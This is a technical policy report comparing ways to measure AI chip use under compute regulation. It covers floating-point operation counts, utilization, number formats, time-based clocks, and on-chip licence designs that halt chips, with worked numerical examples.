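# Measuring the use of AI chips under compute regulation: operations performed, time elapsed, or both

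## What a measure of chip use has to do

AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run artificial intelligence systems. Compute regulation governs AI through rules on these chips and the computing power, or "compute", that they supply. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that this approach is attractive because anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model, whereas chips are physical objects, a few firms dominate key steps in making them, and the work they do comes in units that an inspector can count.

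Some of these rules concern only who may buy a chip, but those that depend on how much the buyer uses it need a measure of use. Some measures count the calculations a chip has performed. Others count time, whether in calendar days, hours switched on, hours rented out or ticks of the chip's internal clock, and some designs combine the two. A chip can stay on for an hour and calculate almost nothing, so counting calculations and counting time can give very different results. Which a regulator should count depends on the purpose of the rule.

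### Operations, rates and number formats

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is fast because it does many simple calculations at once. The common kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as NVIDIA's, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). AI models spend most of their computing on multiplying large grids of numbers, each of which takes a long series of ordinary multiplications and additions. An operation is a single multiplication or addition; *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition. If the numbers are in floating-point notation, the computer's version of scientific notation (12.345 becomes 12345 × 10^-3), the operation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP.

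A total number of operations is easy to confuse with a rate of operations per second because the usual abbreviations look alike. "FLOP" normally stands for the total, while the "teraFLOPS" on a product page are trillions of operations per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled, the rate to its speed, and the chip's peak rate to the car's top speed. Hours of use alone don't determine how many operations a chip has performed, just as a driver who has spent three hours on the road may have covered 30 kilometres or 300.

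The peak rate depends on the number format, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip can process more of them per second. NVIDIA's product page for the H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, lists peak rates for the chip's matrix units of 67 trillion operations per second with 64-bit numbers, 1,979 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The 16-bit and 8-bit figures need correcting before use because they assume "sparsity", a technique that sets half of a model's parameters to zero in a fixed pattern so that the chip can skip them. NVIDIA (2024) notes in a datasheet for the same chip that the rates are half as high without sparsity. The corrected peak is about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, just under 10^15, and twice that with 8-bit numbers.

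An H100's peak rate depends on the number format, so a rule that relies on a peak rate has to name the format. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, described 16-bit numbers as the industry standard for training, judging by public information, with 8-bit numbers showing promise. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can get up to twice as many operations out of the same chip in the same hour.

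### From chips and seconds to a total

Chips in real use do not reach their peak rate for long, because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Utilization is the rate a chip achieves divided by its peak rate. Erben and colleagues put the typical range for training language models at 20% to 60%.

With utilization in hand, the total follows in a few steps. One chip at its peak performs, in one second, a number of operations equal to its peak rate. At 40% utilization it performs 40% of that number. Multiply by the seconds it runs, then by the number of chips, and the result is:

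**operations = number of chips × peak rate × seconds × utilization**

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which accompany the EU's AI Act, give the same formula as one of the ways a developer may estimate the computing that went into a model. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period in which the number is constant and adds up the results. If the cluster mixes types of chip, the developer uses an average peak rate, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

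This report compares the measures using a running example of a cluster of 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second and working at 40% utilization. The cluster performs 4 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 1.3 × 10^26 in a year, and reaches 10^26 after 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. These are round, illustrative numbers, close to those of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The cluster is modest in size. Erben and colleagues note that the AI company xAI had 100,000 H100s running at one site in July 2024. At the same utilization, that many chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

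With the number of chips and their peak rate held constant, utilization alone moves the result a long way:

| Utilization | Operations in one year | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 × 10^26 | 579 days |
| 40% | 1.3 × 10^26 | 289 days |
| 60% | 1.9 × 10^26 | 193 days |
| 100% (the theoretical ceiling) | 3.2 × 10^26 | 116 days |

A time measure accounts for the seconds in the identity, and a count of chip-hours (one chip for one hour) also accounts for the number of chips. Neither accounts for utilization or number format, so two owners with identical chip-hours can differ several times over in the work they get done. An operation count captures the whole product but not the individual factors. For example, 10,000 chips over 289 days and 100,000 chips over 29 days give the same total, so a regulator who knows only the total cannot tell a slow project from a fast one.

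One of the European Commission's worked examples shows how much an estimate of operations can depend on utilization. The developer of a small language model had published the training time, 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. The Commission took a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second, assumed a utilization of 50%, and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The same hours would give about three times as many operations at 60% utilization (7.9 × 10^23) as at 20% (2.6 × 10^23).

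The peak rate can cause similar trouble. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to perform 10^26 operations. But with the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the identity gives roughly 1.6 × 10^26 for those inputs. Either the estimate uses a lower peak, of about 630 trillion per second, or it includes a generous margin. Both readings are reasonable, but someone checking compliance would need to know which one applies.

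### Three aims

Regulators may want to limit a single training run, limit what one owner can compute in a given period, or be able to stop chips from working. Proposals often treat these as one aim, called compute limits, but the first applies to a training run, the second to an owner, and the third to the chips.

A limit on a training run applies to a model. Training is the process in which a model learns from data, and more computing in training has tended to produce a more capable model. That is why the EU's AI Act and a since-revoked American executive order set compute thresholds, numbers of operations above which legal duties apply. Pistillo and colleagues defend such thresholds as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny, but concede that the number of operations does not precisely indicate harm. For this purpose, it does not matter who owns the chips or how long the work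 takes. The total includes operations on rented chips in another country, but not unrelated work on the developer's own chips. The difficulty is that somebody has to know which operations went into which model.

Limiting an owner's computing over a period removes that difficulty, because everything the owner's chips do in that period counts. Heim and colleagues call the available quantity a compute budget, which its holder can spend on one large training run, on several smaller ones or on running finished models for users. In the running example, a year's budget of 1.3 × 10^26 operations would cover one run of 10^26 or a dozen runs of 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 per run would apply to the single run but to none of the dozen, even though the chips do about as much work in both cases. There is a case for counting the whole budget, because the computing used to run a model rises with the number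 of copies in use and their speed. Pistillo and colleagues point out that for a widely used system it can exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude.

A training run that one owner completes within the period can't use more than the owner's total, so capping that total also limits training runs, though crudely. A run can still exceed the cap if it lasts longer than the period or if several owners pool their chips.

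The ability to stop chips concerns their future use. Sastry and colleagues include remote enforcement through the hardware among the options for policymakers, and some designs would have a chip work only while it holds a valid on-chip licence, a signed digital message that permits a stated amount of work. The regulator's concern is then the delay between refusing further permission and the chips stopping. Suppose each of the 10,000 chips holds an allowance of 10^22 operations. At 40% utilization, the allowance lasts 289 days. An owner running the chips at their theoretical peak would exhaust it in 116 days, and one running them at 20% could continue for 579. The allowance fixes how much work remains but gives little indication of when it will end, while a time limit fixes the end date but leaves the amount of work uncertain.

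### Where to take the reading

The numbers could come from the developer's records, the compute provider's or the chip's own. These records do not all contain the same factors of the identity.

The developer knows the most about how much computation went into a model. According to Erben and colleagues, a hardware-based estimate needs the chips' specifications and logs of GPU utilization over the whole run, and a developer spending large sums on computing will keep careful accounts of it anyway. The developer can also work out the total without data from the chips, using the size of the model and the amount of training data, and is best placed to say which operations belonged to which model. The European Commission therefore leaves the estimate to the developer, who may choose any method that in its best judgement gives a result accurate to within 30%. However, this means the regulated party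 reports on itself, and Heim and colleagues warn that the incentives to obscure the figures are growing.

A compute provider, a company that rents out computing power, keeps billing records of which hardware a customer had and for how many hours. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find these records very hard or impossible to falsify. The provider can multiply the number of chips by their peak rate, the hours and an assumed utilization to get what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical budget. Some providers also collect the actual utilization of their machines, which gives a better, empirical estimate. Those that don't have, in effect, only a count of rented chip-hours. Providers normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data, so they have to infer what the work was for. When an AI company runs its own data centres, as several of the largest do, the provider is also no longer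 independent of the customer.

The chip itself can carry a usage meter, a counter that records its activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the research organisation RAND, reports that the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and power consumption. Engineers included them for debugging. The paper rates them as the cheapest basis for a regulatory meter but the weakest against cheating by the chip's owner. More ambitious designs would also show which model the computation was for. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure processor alongside each accelerator that would attach a verifiable "receipt" to every intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it. Adding up the receipts back to the model's random starting point would give the total for that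 model, however many chips had worked on it.

An inspector without access to any of these records can establish less. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from sensors outside the chip. One option it sets out is to count active chip-hours, which requires evidence only that the chip was working, not of how hard it was working. This is a practical reason to measure time, regardless of how well time measures work.

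An operator's honest report of a training run can differ from a meter's count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra operations come from recomputation, in which the chips discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again when needed. The European Commission lets developers leave recomputation out of their estimates, but a meter that counts every operation on the chip would include it. Anyone comparing the two figures needs to decide beforehand whether recomputation counts, or an honest developer will appear to have hidden a third of the operations.

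## Counting operations

An operation count records how much arithmetic a chip, a cluster or a training run has done. It rises only while the chips are calculating, so idle time adds nothing to it.

Compute thresholds rely on the link between training operations and capability. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Kaplan and colleagues, who found in 2020 that a model's performance follows a power law, now known as a scaling law. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in operations cuts the model's prediction error by the same proportion. If the exponent were 0.05, for example, ten times the operations would cut the error by 11% and a hundred times by 21%.

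Counting operations also has practical advantages. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate the total before training starts, and that an outsider can check how much hardware the developer used without seeing the model. Operations also cost money, so a high threshold mostly affects developers with large budgets.

A rule still has to define which calculations count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) reports that no standard method exists and identifies only two published sets of guidelines. One is the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers.

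### Arithmetic units, number formats and zeros

Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, counts the pair as two operations because chip makers do so when they state peak rates. Some profilers, which are programs that log what software does on a chip, count the pair as one. Two people honestly measuring the same training run could therefore report counts that differ by a factor of two.

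Erben and colleagues would let developers who estimate operations from the model's design leave out the small amount of arithmetic that is not matrix multiplication. An estimate from the hardware includes it anyway. The Frontier Model Forum accepts any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.

Whole-number (integer) arithmetic matters more, because AI models can run on it. The Frontier Model Forum counts integer operations the same as floating-point ones, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the institute's database of AI models, reports integer operations for older models that used them. O'Gara and colleagues, however, list the use of a chip's floating-point units and integer units as separate quantities to meter. A meter on the floating-point units alone would miss the main computation of a model running in 8-bit integers.

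The operation count also depends on the number format. The table below gives the count for one H100 running for one hour at 40% utilization, based on NVIDIA's published peak rates. The H100 is no longer NVIDIA's newest chip, but the pattern doesn't depend on the chip's age.

| Number format | Operations, all counted equally (× 10^18) | Operations multiplied by number of bits (× 10^18) |
|---|---|---|
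| 64-bit | 0.1 | 6 |
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 23 |
| 8-bit | 2.8 | 23 |
| 16-bit, skipped zeros counted as work | 2.8 | 46 |
| 8-bit, skipped zeros counted as work | 5.7 | 46 |

Using 16-bit instead of 64-bit numbers raises the total more than tenfold because the H100's designers devoted most of the chip's matrix arithmetic to short numbers. On a newer chip that supports 4-bit numbers, the hourly total at 4 bits would be about four times the 16-bit total, since it doubles at 8 bits and again at 4.

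Both the Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues would count all of these operations equally. They argue that capability depends much more on the number of operations than on their precision. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. The alternative is to multiply each operation by its number of bits, as American export rules do when rating a chip's peak performance. This makes the 16-bit and 8-bit hours equal, which is sensible for comparing hardware. But it would create a loophole in a limit on training, because a developer who moved from 16 to 8 bits could perform twice as many operations under the same limit and lose little capability per operation.

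The case for counting operations equally at every precision is weaker at 4 bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and a comparison of 32-bit with 16-bit training is poor evidence about such coarse arithmetic. Regulators may have some time to study the question. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* describes a slow spread across the field, but the early adopters tended to be among the largest models of their year, the ones thresholds are meant to catch.

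Some experimental models go further and restrict their parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to one bit, so that additions replace most of the multiplications. Erben and colleagues suggest counting the operations such a model actually performs, and estimate that the count could fall by a factor of about 38. But they derive that factor from the energy the arithmetic uses, so applying it would turn the count into a measure of energy. If the multiplications disappear and the additions remain, the number of operations falls by only about half.

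Skipped zeros are easier to handle. Erben and colleagues would count only operations on non-zero parameters, which rules out the last two rows of the table because they use the advertised rates with sparsity. They apply the same principle to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. If a model has a trillion parameters and uses 50 billion at a time, counting all of them would overstate the work twentyfold.

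### Repeated, discarded and borrowed work

Developers repeat some calculations and discard the results of others. The Frontier Model Forum doesn't count calculations repeated to save memory, because it says they add nothing to the model's capability. It also excludes operations used on versions of a model that the developer abandons. Erben and colleagues agree, because they treat failed experiments as contributions to general knowledge. This may leave out many operations, since developers use a lot of computing on experiments. Work lost to hardware faults matters less. A chip failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilization by only about 1%.

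Operations performed outside the main training loop can far outnumber those within it. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each good move and only 10^11 to learn from it. Including the search therefore multiplies the total by more than 500. Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on that model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's search counts because it generated positions suited to the program's current level of play. Generating text with a different model would not count, since any developer could reuse that text. However, the preamble to the EU's AI Act lists generating such data among the activities that enhance a model.

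The two sets of advice differ on how to count operations for combined models. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 operations each, joins them and trains the result a little further, the Frontier Model Forum would treat this as one model and add up all the computation, giving just over 10^26. For models built from existing parts, Erben and colleagues would by default use the figure for the largest component, which gives about 10^25. They concede that a developer could hide operations by attaching many slightly smaller models to a large one, but say they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

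An on-chip counter does not resolve any of this, because it counts operations from failed experiments together with those from the final run and omits operations on someone else's chips.

### Why a busy chip can have a low count

Before a chip can calculate with a number, it has to fetch the number from memory. If each fetched number is used in only a few calculations, the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a "pause button" for AI training, describes this with a ratio called arithmetic intensity, which is operations per second divided by memory operations per second. When the ratio is low, memory speed limits how fast the chip can calculate.

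Generating text is the standard case of a chip running far below its peak rate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read every parameter in use and apply it in one multiplication and one addition. In 16-bit form a parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip performs one operation for each byte it reads. Suppose the chip in the running example can read 3 × 10^12 bytes a second, a little less than an H100. When it serves one conversation, it performs 3 × 10^12 operations a second, or 0.3% of its peak rate of 10^15. The operator can raise this by serving several conversations together, because the chip then reads the parameters once to produce a token for each of them. With 17 conversations, utilization reaches about 5%.

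Training performs many more operations per reading, because the chips process many tokens at once. Erben and colleagues mention batches of 16 million tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In an hour, one chip performs 1.8 × 10^17 operations at 5% utilization and 1.44 × 10^18, eight times as many, at the 40% utilization of the training case. A cluster of 10,000 chips running continuously would reach 10^26 operations in 289 days of training but would need more than six years of text generation at 5%.

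A low count therefore doesn't show that a chip was idle. A count equal to an eighth of a full day's training could come from a chip that generated text all day, or from one that trained a model for three hours and then was idle. A record of memory traffic would help distinguish these cases, and O'Gara and colleagues include memory transfers in what a licence could limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use memory speed and the speed of connections between chips only for secondary checks, since both are too complicated and variable to be the main trigger for a pause.

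More simultaneous conversations or faster memory would raise utilization above 5%, so a regulator can't rely on a fixed low figure when converting a text-generating cluster's hours into operations.

### Estimating from the hardware or from the model

The alternative to the hardware formula starts from the design of the model. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Hence:

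**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The formula ignores some work that grows with the length of the texts. Erben and colleagues compare it with a fuller calculation that includes this work and gives 4.06 × 10^25. The formula's result is about 6% too low, a small error compared with the uncertainty over utilization.

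An inspector can check a developer's reported operation count against the hardware. Meta used 16,384 H100s. At 989 trillion operations per second each and 40% utilization, close to what Meta reported, the cluster performs about 6.5 × 10^18 operations per second and would need 68 days for the whole run. If an inspector learned that the cluster had worked on the model for 100 days, they would have reason to ask why. Either utilization was only about 27%, or the chips performed about 5.6 × 10^25 operations and the developer left nearly a third of them out of its count.

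For 23 models with enough published information, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators apply the threshold to an average of the two. The choice of average can matter when the estimates are near the threshold. They recommend the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in their annex. With estimates of 0.85 × 10^26 and 1.19 × 10^26, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^26 and the harmonic mean is 0.992 × 10^26, so only the geometric mean exceeds a threshold of 10^26.

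The Frontier Model Forum considers calculating operations from the model more precise than estimating them from the hardware, and often preferable. The calculation can assign operations to particular techniques and does not depend on the number format. Erben and colleagues nonetheless prefer the hardware estimate for regulation because it works for any training method and doesn't require the developer to reveal the model's design or the size of its dataset, which are often trade secrets. However, if a chip runs two jobs at once, the usual utilization figures do not separate them. If the jobs use different formats, Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the peak rate of the shortest format, which may overstate the total.

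Newer training methods also complicate the model-based formula. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from how well they score. Generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which the developer has to add to the six per parameter for each token the model trains on. Because generation is often limited by memory speed, it can occupy a cluster for a long time while adding comparatively little to the count.

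### Allowances denominated in operations

Counting operations also makes it possible to limit them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose giving each chip a finite budget of floating-point operations. A counter in the chip's firmware or hardware tracks how many it has performed, and once the budget runs out the chip shuts down or slows severely until its user obtains a new licence. A national regulator or treaty body would set the budgets and could refuse to renew them, for instance if someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country. The chip needs no internet connection, since a person can deliver the licence on physical media. Intel already uses a similar method for some processor features, which customers switch on by buying a licence.

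The proposal distinguishes these renewable licences from a hard cap, which halts a training run when it is about to exceed an authorised total. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect firmware licences to be possible within a year but easy to tamper with, and the stronger hardware version to take several years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in 2026, still classes on-chip operation metering as a technology that needs research and development and has no working prototype.

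An allowance in operations has the advantage of limiting the total arithmetic an owner can do, however skilfully they run the chips. An owner who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers uses up the allowance twice as fast but can't do any more operations with it. Better software also uses it up faster without raising the limit.

A per-chip cap is much less effective at limiting a training run, because developers spread large runs over many chips. If each chip is allowed 10^21 operations, an owner of 10,000 chips can perform 10^25 in total, short of a 10^26 threshold that an owner of 100,000 chips can reach. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a developer could split a large run into smaller ones that each stay under the cap, and they call for checks across clusters and possibly limits on cluster size. Capping the run itself requires a way to add up the work across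 chips, such as receipts that travel with the intermediate results.

The pause would also take effect at different times on different chips, because how long an allowance lasts depends on utilization. With 10^21 operations left on each chip, clusters training at 40% utilization would halt within about a month, while chips generating text at 5% could keep running for most of a year. That may be what a regulator worried about training wants. The proposal does not clearly distinguish work from time, since it describes the budgets in FLOP but also calls the licences "time-limited". O'Gara and colleagues treat the choice of quantity as an open research question and report that one designer preferred clock cycles, a measure of time.

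### Are operations comparable across chip designs?

A broader objection, dating from 2026, is that operations on different AI chips may no longer be comparable. They were roughly alike when nearly all AI chips were GPUs or close relatives, but newer designs differ in their basic arithmetic and in how they store data. One company's accelerator uses a procedure called tensor contraction to work on grids with many dimensions at once, and each of its operations supposedly does more than a GPU operation. Other designs keep the model in very fast memory on the chip. If operations vary from chip to chip, adding them up across a mixed fleet would be like adding miles to kilometres.

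Defining operations by the mathematics resolves most of these problems. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size*, which describes experiments in estimating operations, calculates its reference count from the sizes of the grids a program multiplies. Multiplying an m × k grid by a k × n grid counts as 2 × m × k × n operations, regardless of the number format or how the hardware gets the answer. For two 1,000 × 1,000 grids, that is a billion multiplications and almost a billion additions. The same method works for tensor contraction, because each number in the result is still a sum of products that can be counted. A chip that handles the whole contraction at once may move less data and finish sooner, but the operation count is the same.

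The relation between a chip's peak rate and the work it does varies from design to design. If the chip running the text generator at 5% utilization had memory ten times as fast, and memory remained the bottleneck, utilization would rise to 50% with no change in the peak rate. An estimate that applied a typical GPU utilization to the new chip would be badly wrong, whereas a true operation count would record ten times the work. The diversity of chips is therefore a serious objection to estimates based on data sheets, and if anything a reason to prefer actual counts.

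The objection still partly applies to circuits. A chip's internal counter records events such as instructions, so the mathematical definition is useful only if the manufacturer can say how many multiplications and additions each event contains. The software tool in *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* avoids this problem by intercepting the size of every grid as the program runs, but it needs access to the program. One-bit models and circuits that don't multiply in the usual sense would still need their own rules.

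### How well operations still track capability

Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly correlated with better prediction of the next token. But they find that the number of operations correlates only weakly with average scores across many practical tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

Algorithmic progress further weakens the link between operations and capability, since developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that added only about 2% to its operations. In another of their examples, training Tülu 405B to prefer better answers raised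 its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2, using roughly 5 × 10^20 operations on top of some 4 × 10^25 in the original model. The gain is modest, but the training increased the operation count by only about one part in 80,000, which is too little for a threshold to detect.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the computing used to train the teacher. Policies typically count only the student's training, so a student can fall far below a threshold that its teacher exceeded while having nearly the same abilities. Adding the teacher's operations to the student's total would prevent this, but it would count the same operations again for every student.

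Developers have also moved more of their computing to the stages after initial training. Erben and colleagues put the share for these stages at about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason step by step, and admit that they would not have predicted such a shift a year earlier. A rule can count this work in a training total, but that total can't include the operations that a reasoning model performs for each answer once it is in use, even though more operations can improve the same model's answers.

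Erben and colleagues still consider training operations the best measure before a model's release. The less compute-intensive techniques still build on extensive initial training, and developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to save money. Training totals for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. These observations support using operations to identify the largest models of a given year, but give much less support to treating 10^25 or 10^26 operations as a fixed level of capability. The evidence dates from 2025 and earlier, and it is becoming outdated because training methods change within months.

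The difference matters when regulators revise a threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues would lower the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with fewer operations than before, to try to hold capability constant. Erben and colleagues would raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, to try to hold constant the number of models that a regulator has to examine.

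## Counting time

A measure of time records how long a chip was running or available, whatever it was calculating, so it needs no rules about number formats, skipped zeros or abandoned experiments. But it does need a rule about when counting starts and stops. "A month of use" can mean a calendar month, a month with the power on, a month of rental or a certain number of ticks of the chip's clock. For the same chip in the same month, these can differ by nearly a factor of two.

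### Four clocks

Calendar time runs from a fixed date, such as the day of sale or the day a licence takes effect, and keeps running even if the owner leaves the chip unused in a warehouse. To enforce a date by itself, a chip needs a real-time clock, which keeps the actual date and time. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish this kind of clock from one that measures the time since the chip last started up and from a count of the chip's total clock cycles.

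Powered-on time, or uptime, runs from when the chip starts up until it loses power, including any time it is idle. A simple uptime counter resets to zero at every restart, so recording a lifetime total also requires memory that keeps its contents without power.

Allocated hours depend on a contract, starting when a compute provider assigns hardware to a customer and stopping when the customer returns it or the reservation ends. According to Heim and colleagues, providers bill on-demand machines in units from seconds to hours and reserved machines in units from days to months. No major provider publishes exactly how it measures and invoices this time, so a rule based on rented hours would need its own definition. The rule would also have to convert machines into chips, since renting an eight-chip server for one hour counts as eight chip-hours.

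Clock cycles are the ticks that synchronize a chip's circuits. The cycle count rises while the clock runs and stops when the power goes off. But the clock's speed varies, because chips slow down to save energy or avoid overheating.

Suppose a provider buys a chip at the start of a 30-day month, leaves it in its crate for five days, and keeps it switched on for the other 25. A customer rents the chip for 20 of those 25 days and computes on it for 15 of those 20. The chip runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 GHz) while computing and at a fifth of that speed while switched on but idle.

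| Clock | Starts | Stops | Reading after the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | On the date of sale or licensing | Never, unless the rule sets an end date | 30 days |
| Powered-on time | When the chip starts up | When it loses power | 25 days |
| Allocated hours | When a customer receives the chip | When the customer returns it or the reservation ends | 20 days |
| Clock cycles | When the chip's clock starts ticking | When the clock stops | 2.5 × 10^15, equal to 17 days at full speed |

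The chip did 15 days' work. Someone might estimate its operations by assuming 40% utilization while it was working and applying that figure to all the time each measure recorded. The estimate would be 100% too high using calendar time, a third too high using rented hours, and about 13% too high using cycles.

### A licence measured in clock cycles

One of the most detailed designs for on-chip licences counts clock cycles. The general idea appeared earlier in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, which proposed a security module that would let an AI chip work only while it held an up-to-date licence key from the manufacturer or a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that could run in firmware, the low-level software built into a chip,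 so that owners could add it to chips they already had.

A licence in this design is a small file containing a number of clock cycles (10^15 in the paper's example), the ID of the one chip that may use it, and a number identifying the licence itself. The regulator signs the file with a private cryptographic key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, so the chip can confirm that the regulator issued the licence and that nobody has altered it since. The owner could apply for licences by emailing the regulator a list of chips.

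When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for an unused licence. It checks that the licence names this particular chip, that the signature is genuine and that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example). It also checks that the licence's number is higher than any it has already used, so that an owner can't use the same file twice. If no licence passes, the chip sends an error message requesting one and won't compute. If one passes, the chip records its number as used, adds its allowance of cycles to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. An owner who has stored several might not notice the change.

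Petrie gives four reasons for counting cycles:

1. Cycles are the closest proxy for the time a chip has been in use, and time is a simple quantity to regulate.
2. The design only has to enable or disable chips, so it doesn't need a finer measure.
3. All AI chips can keep track of their cycles.
4. A chip probably has several clocks, and comparing them could reveal that someone has tampered with one.

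The choice to count time depends heavily on the design's limited aim. A regulator who wants smuggled chips to stop working doesn't need to know whether the smuggler is training a model or generating text. The firmware is also easier to write because it doesn't have to tell these uses apart. Petrie expects it to be simpler than the limits NVIDIA placed on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, which had to distinguish mining from other work.

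O'Gara and colleagues describe this design as treating cycles as an effective proxy for the number of operations used in training. The original paper makes the weaker claim that cycles are a proxy for time, which is easier to defend because operations per cycle vary with the workload. A chip training at 40% utilization performs eight times as many operations per cycle as the same chip generating text at 5%.

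The paper gives no clock speed, so the length of its example licence depends on the chip. If each chip in the running example ticks at 1.7 GHz, then:

**10^15 cycles ÷ (1.7 × 10^9 cycles per second) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days**

With a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second, the chip can perform at most about 5.9 × 10^20 operations in that time. At 40% utilization it performs about 2.4 × 10^20.

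The cluster of 10,000 chips takes 289 days to reach 10^26 operations, so each chip would need 43 of these licences. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need five per chip to reach the same total. The licences don't limit the size of a training run, but they give the regulator a chance to stop it about once a week, provided the owner hasn't saved up licences in advance.

The chip also loses any unused allowance when it powers off. If it restarts two days into a licence, it loses the remaining 4.8 days' worth of cycles, and the owner has to use another licence. Petrie accepts this because keeping the balance would require rewritable memory that the owner couldn't alter. Because unused cycles can be lost, the number of licences a chip has used gives only an upper limit on the cycles it has run.

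Memory also affects how large each licence should be. If a chip with 100 spare bits permanently changed one bit for every licence it used, and each licence covered 6.8 days, it would run out of bits in less than two years. Larger licences would make the bits last longer, but a chip with a fresh licence could then run for longer after the regulator refused to issue more.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a later design that counts operations instead of cycles. It replaces the single meter with thousands of small circuits spread across the chip, each with its own allowance. The allowance is zero when the chip powers on, rises when the circuit receives a valid licence and falls by one for each operation the circuit authorises. The chip still needs permission that runs out, because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded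 and disconnected from the internet.

An "operation" in this design is whatever small task the circuit controls, which might be an addition or sending a packet of data left or right. The allowance therefore measures activity, though not in FLOP, and a chip with nothing to do would use up little of it. Yet Petrie also discusses daily and monthly licences, as though the allowance were a length of time. An allowance that lasts one day on a chip that is always busy will last two days on a chip that is busy half the time. A regulator who needs chips to stop by a certain date would have to account for this difference.

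### What a cycle or an hour is worth

A given chip can perform only a fixed maximum number of operations per cycle. For the example chip, that maximum is about 590,000, its peak rate divided by its clock speed. If the clock slows, the peak rate falls in proportion. The next table compares the licence of 10^15 cycles with one that lasts exactly seven days, at three clock speeds.

| Clock speed | Duration of 10^15 cycles | Most operations in 10^15 cycles | Most operations in seven days |
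|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 GHz | 9.6 days | 5.9 × 10^20 | 4.3 × 10^20 |
| 1.7 GHz | 6.8 days | 5.9 × 10^20 | 6.0 × 10^20 |
| 2.0 GHz | 5.8 days | 5.9 × 10^20 | 7.1 × 10^20 |

Although cycles are a measure of time, they behave partly like a measure of work. An owner who can't get another licence could slow the clock to keep the chip running longer, but the maximum number of operations would stay the same.

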